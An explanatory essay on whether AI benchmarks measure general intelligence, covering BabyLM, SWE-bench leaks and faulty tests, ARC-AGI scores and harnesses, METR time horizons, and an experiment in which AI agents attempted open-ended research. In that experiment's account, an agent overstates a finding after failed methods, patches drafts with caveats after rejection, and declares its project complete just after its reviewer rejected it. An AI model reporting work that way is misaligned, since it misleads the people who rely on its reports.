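### Children need far fewer words

Children learn to speak from far fewer words than large language models are trained on. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears 100 million in about 14 years. Llama 3's training set contained about 12 trillion words, 120,000 times as many.

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much of this gap better training can close. The competition's two main tracks limit the training text to 10 million and 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Much of their advantage came from a redesigned network. Many teams presented simple text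 before difficult text, as one might with a child, but this mostly failed.

The challenge mainly tests grammar and basic language understanding, so these results don't show that 100 million words are enough for everything a chatbot does. Grammar consists largely of rules that recur in almost every sentence, whereas medicine and history contain millions of separate facts, and no child learns them all either. A fair comparison would count only the data needed for abilities that children and models share, which would make the gap smaller than 120,000-fold.

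Children also have advantages that a word count leaves out. They see and handle the things people talk about, they can ask questions, and they inherit a brain that evolution has shaped for learning. The human genome is too small to store anything like a language model's training text, since it holds less than a gigabyte and Llama 3's training text takes up about 60,000 gigabytes. But it could still encode a very good inductive bias, which may need little space. A convolutional network's bias, for example, takes only a few lines of code.

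The gap in data efficiency between the brain and current models shows that much better learning methods are possible, but a less efficient learner might still reach the same abilities. A developer can collect trillions of words once and copy the trained model as often as necessary, so inefficient learning may be practical wherever enough data exist. Where they don't, the inefficiency limits what a system can do. For example, in the first week of an outbreak of a new disease, doctors may have only a dozen cases to learn from, and a developer can't buy more.

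## Do trained systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

People often have to solve problems they haven't seen before, as a doctor does when facing a new disease. A test of general intelligence therefore needs problems that differ from a system's training data, since the system may score well on familiar problems from memory. Suppose a model can solve 40% of new problems of some kind, but its training text included the answers to half of the test. If it has memorized those answers and solves 40% of the remaining problems, it will score about 70%.

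Problems differ from a system's training data by degree. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner, human or machine, can be good at problems that have nothing in common with its experience or its inductive bias. The question is therefore how far from its training data a system can still succeed, and how much new experience it needs to do so.

### Leaks and faulty tests

Test questions can end up in the training text along with their answers. The text may also contain near-duplicates, such as the same problem with different names. Developers can also train a model on huge numbers of problems in a test's format, so that little in the test is new to the model.

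Some problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, leaked into models' training data. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault in an open-source Python project. The model is given the fault report and the code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI, which assembled this version in 2024, stopped using it in February 2026 for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had GPT-5 question three leading models about the problems, and all three could reproduce details of some of them from memory. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the fix.

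Many of the hidden tests were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one hidden test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without leaked information, the highest possible score without leaks would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, so a score near 80% is hard to interpret.

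OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew that recommendation after auditing this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% are sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on broken tasks. Some of the tests are so lenient that they accept an incomplete fix. The audits make both benchmarks poor evidence that models can handle unfamiliar code, though they don't show that models can't.

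### Measuring how fast a system learns

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how skilled it already is. By this measure, a person who learns to play decent chess in an afternoon can score higher than a program that plays well after millions of practice games. The ability to learn is closer than skill to what people mean by intelligence.

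Chollet's benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair is 3×3, with some cells coloured and the rest black, and the second is 9×9. The rule is to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the whole small grid, and every black cell with a black 3×3 block. If the new grid has five coloured cells in the shape of an X, the answer is a large X made of five small ones. There are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ ways to fill 81 cells with black and one other colour, so a test taker has almost no chance of finding the answer by random guessing.

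The puzzles require no language or outside facts, and people take about 30 seconds on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models barely improved scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. One important technique was test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the few examples in each puzzle.

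Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well on the puzzles (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). In July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize also found that, as of March 2026, models that answer without reasoning first still did badly, so predicting text alone does not seem to have been enough.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format, but each puzzle combines several rules and takes people about five minutes. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports two higher scores from commercial models in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, and a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly tested and revised Gemini 3 Pro's solutions scored 54%.

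The official puzzles are secret, but the foundation believes that developers' training has made them less novel to models. A developer can use a model to generate similar puzzles, check its solutions, train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation quotes Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt gave only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This shows that the model had learned the format, which it could have done from public puzzles that had been online for years, but not how much this raised its score.

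### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The foundation made the secret games different from the public ones to limit the effect of training on similar games. It also rejected games in which random play could complete any level beyond the first.

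The score depends on the number of actions a player needs, compared with people who played the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A player who takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level. The foundation caps the ratio at 1.15. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. At launch, the best model scored 0.5%.

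Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses, which are software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write down, so after every move the model has to resume its reasoning from those notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

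| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, as OpenAI had already found with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out was a score on the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

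The lower figure is better for comparing companies' models, but the higher one is fair evidence of what the whole system can do, because the extra memory contains no advice about the games. Scores from a harness written for particular games are weaker evidence. The foundation cites one such harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games. But Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. The score also leaves out everything a player learned before the game began,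 so it measures only part of Chollet's idea.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It had said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Outsiders also can't check how many similar games a company used in training. Still, memory alone doesn't easily explain these scores, since the scored games were secret and intentionally unlike the public ones.

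### Difficult mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between, 42% of those in FrontierMath as a whole having contained errors. But if errors were about as common in Tier 4, a perfect solver would have scored well over 50% on the original set, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Astra did far worse on the Erdős conjectures, which nobody had settled, than on these problems, whose writers already know the answers.

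METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long experts need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

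METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tests contain too few tasks that long. Its latest update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the tests are also software tasks that a program can score. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, said that the connection with real-world impact was unclear and that the models of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled office work.

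Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

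A 50% success rate is too low for most work. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever the task becomes twice as long. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, it succeeds 80% of the time (odds of four to one) on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. The real curve differs between models, but the horizon always shrinks as the required reliability rises.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that practical horizons are also growing more slowly. Inside OpenAI, the length of research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far less from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. This evidence is useful because it comes from real work. But employees choose which tasks to give the AI, and if they choose harder ones as the models improve, the figures will understate progress.

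### Research with no answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of work that no program can score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers on AI and gave it to Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The answers weren't on the web, so the model couldn't have memorised them. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what it wrote.

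The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The model did all the engineering, including repairing faulty cloud machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected it to fail at this. Its early ideas resembled the authors' own, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. In one project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, it had to find a way to detect when data have changed too much for a model to be trusted. After its first few methods failed, it wrote a paper claiming that such a model's internal numbers contain no useful signal, a claim one reviewer called "a huge leap".

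The model also had AI reviewers, which rejected its drafts and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. It responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both projects ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes on one of the questions, but it spent its whole budget in two days.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also did not compare the AI with human researchers. The original authors worked for months, and a good researcher with six days might have failed too. However, the reviewers objected mainly to poor judgement, which more time would not necessarily have fixed. The experiment is good evidence about models from mid-2026,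 but newer ones may do better.

Models also struggle with less ambitious work. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Reliability is part of the problem. On a test of financial analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra gave correct answers in all five attempts on 62.5% of the questions, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on any given attempt would get about the same result.

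People also get better at a job by doing it. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which three leading models played a complicated board game 30 times. The models could write down lessons after each game, but they didn't improve. Astra did learn new games, so this inability isn't general, but the ARC games it learned are short and give clear signs of progress.

There is less evidence about physical work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is impressive for a robot in live production, but it still failed about once in every 25 attempts, and the result covers only a single task in an orderly setting.

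### How experts read the results

AI companies tend to emphasise the trend. Anthropic said in June 2026 that, if it continues, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation that supports a similar view. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings.

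This is compatible with the poor grades that Kirgis and colleagues report, because a model that does the engineering can speed up research even if people still have to choose the questions and notice when an approach has failed.

Gary Marcus disputed in September that Astra was AGI, which fits the evidence, since ARC Prize also declines to call it AGI. Yann LeCun makes a broader claim. He still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His claim is harder to judge. Astra built working models of unfamiliar games, which is the ability he thought language models would lack, but those games are far simpler than the physical world he has in mind.

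The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, before Astra. The experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050, and the median among forecasters with strong track records was 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the typical expert is underestimating progress. Such forecasts depend as much on assumptions about how benchmark performance carries over to jobs as on the benchmark results.

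### Doing as well as people without resembling them

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that strict enough tests will always show that AI systems aren't human-like. So far they seem to be right, as a psychologist could easily tell Astra and the research agents from people. Astra finished levels in about half the usual number of moves and kept its notes in its own algebraic shorthand. The research agents could revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, yet one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.

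But a difference from people can be an advantage. Astra needed half as many moves as people did, which makes it a less accurate copy of a human player but a more efficient player. When ARC-AGI-3 was launched, strict testing showed a large gap in ability between AI systems and people. Six months later, under the same rules, most of that gap had closed, even though Astra had not become more human-like.

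The prediction about likeness is also hard to refute, because whenever a test finds no difference, someone can ask for a stricter one. A prediction about ability is easier to check if it names a task that people can do and trained systems won't be able to do. ARC Prize made one about learning new games efficiently, and it held for about half a year. Open-ended research is now a better task to name, because no program can score it, so developers can't easily train for it. We would learn much more about general intelligence by repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with more questions, newer models and human researchers on the same deadline than by running another test of whether a machine behaves like a person.
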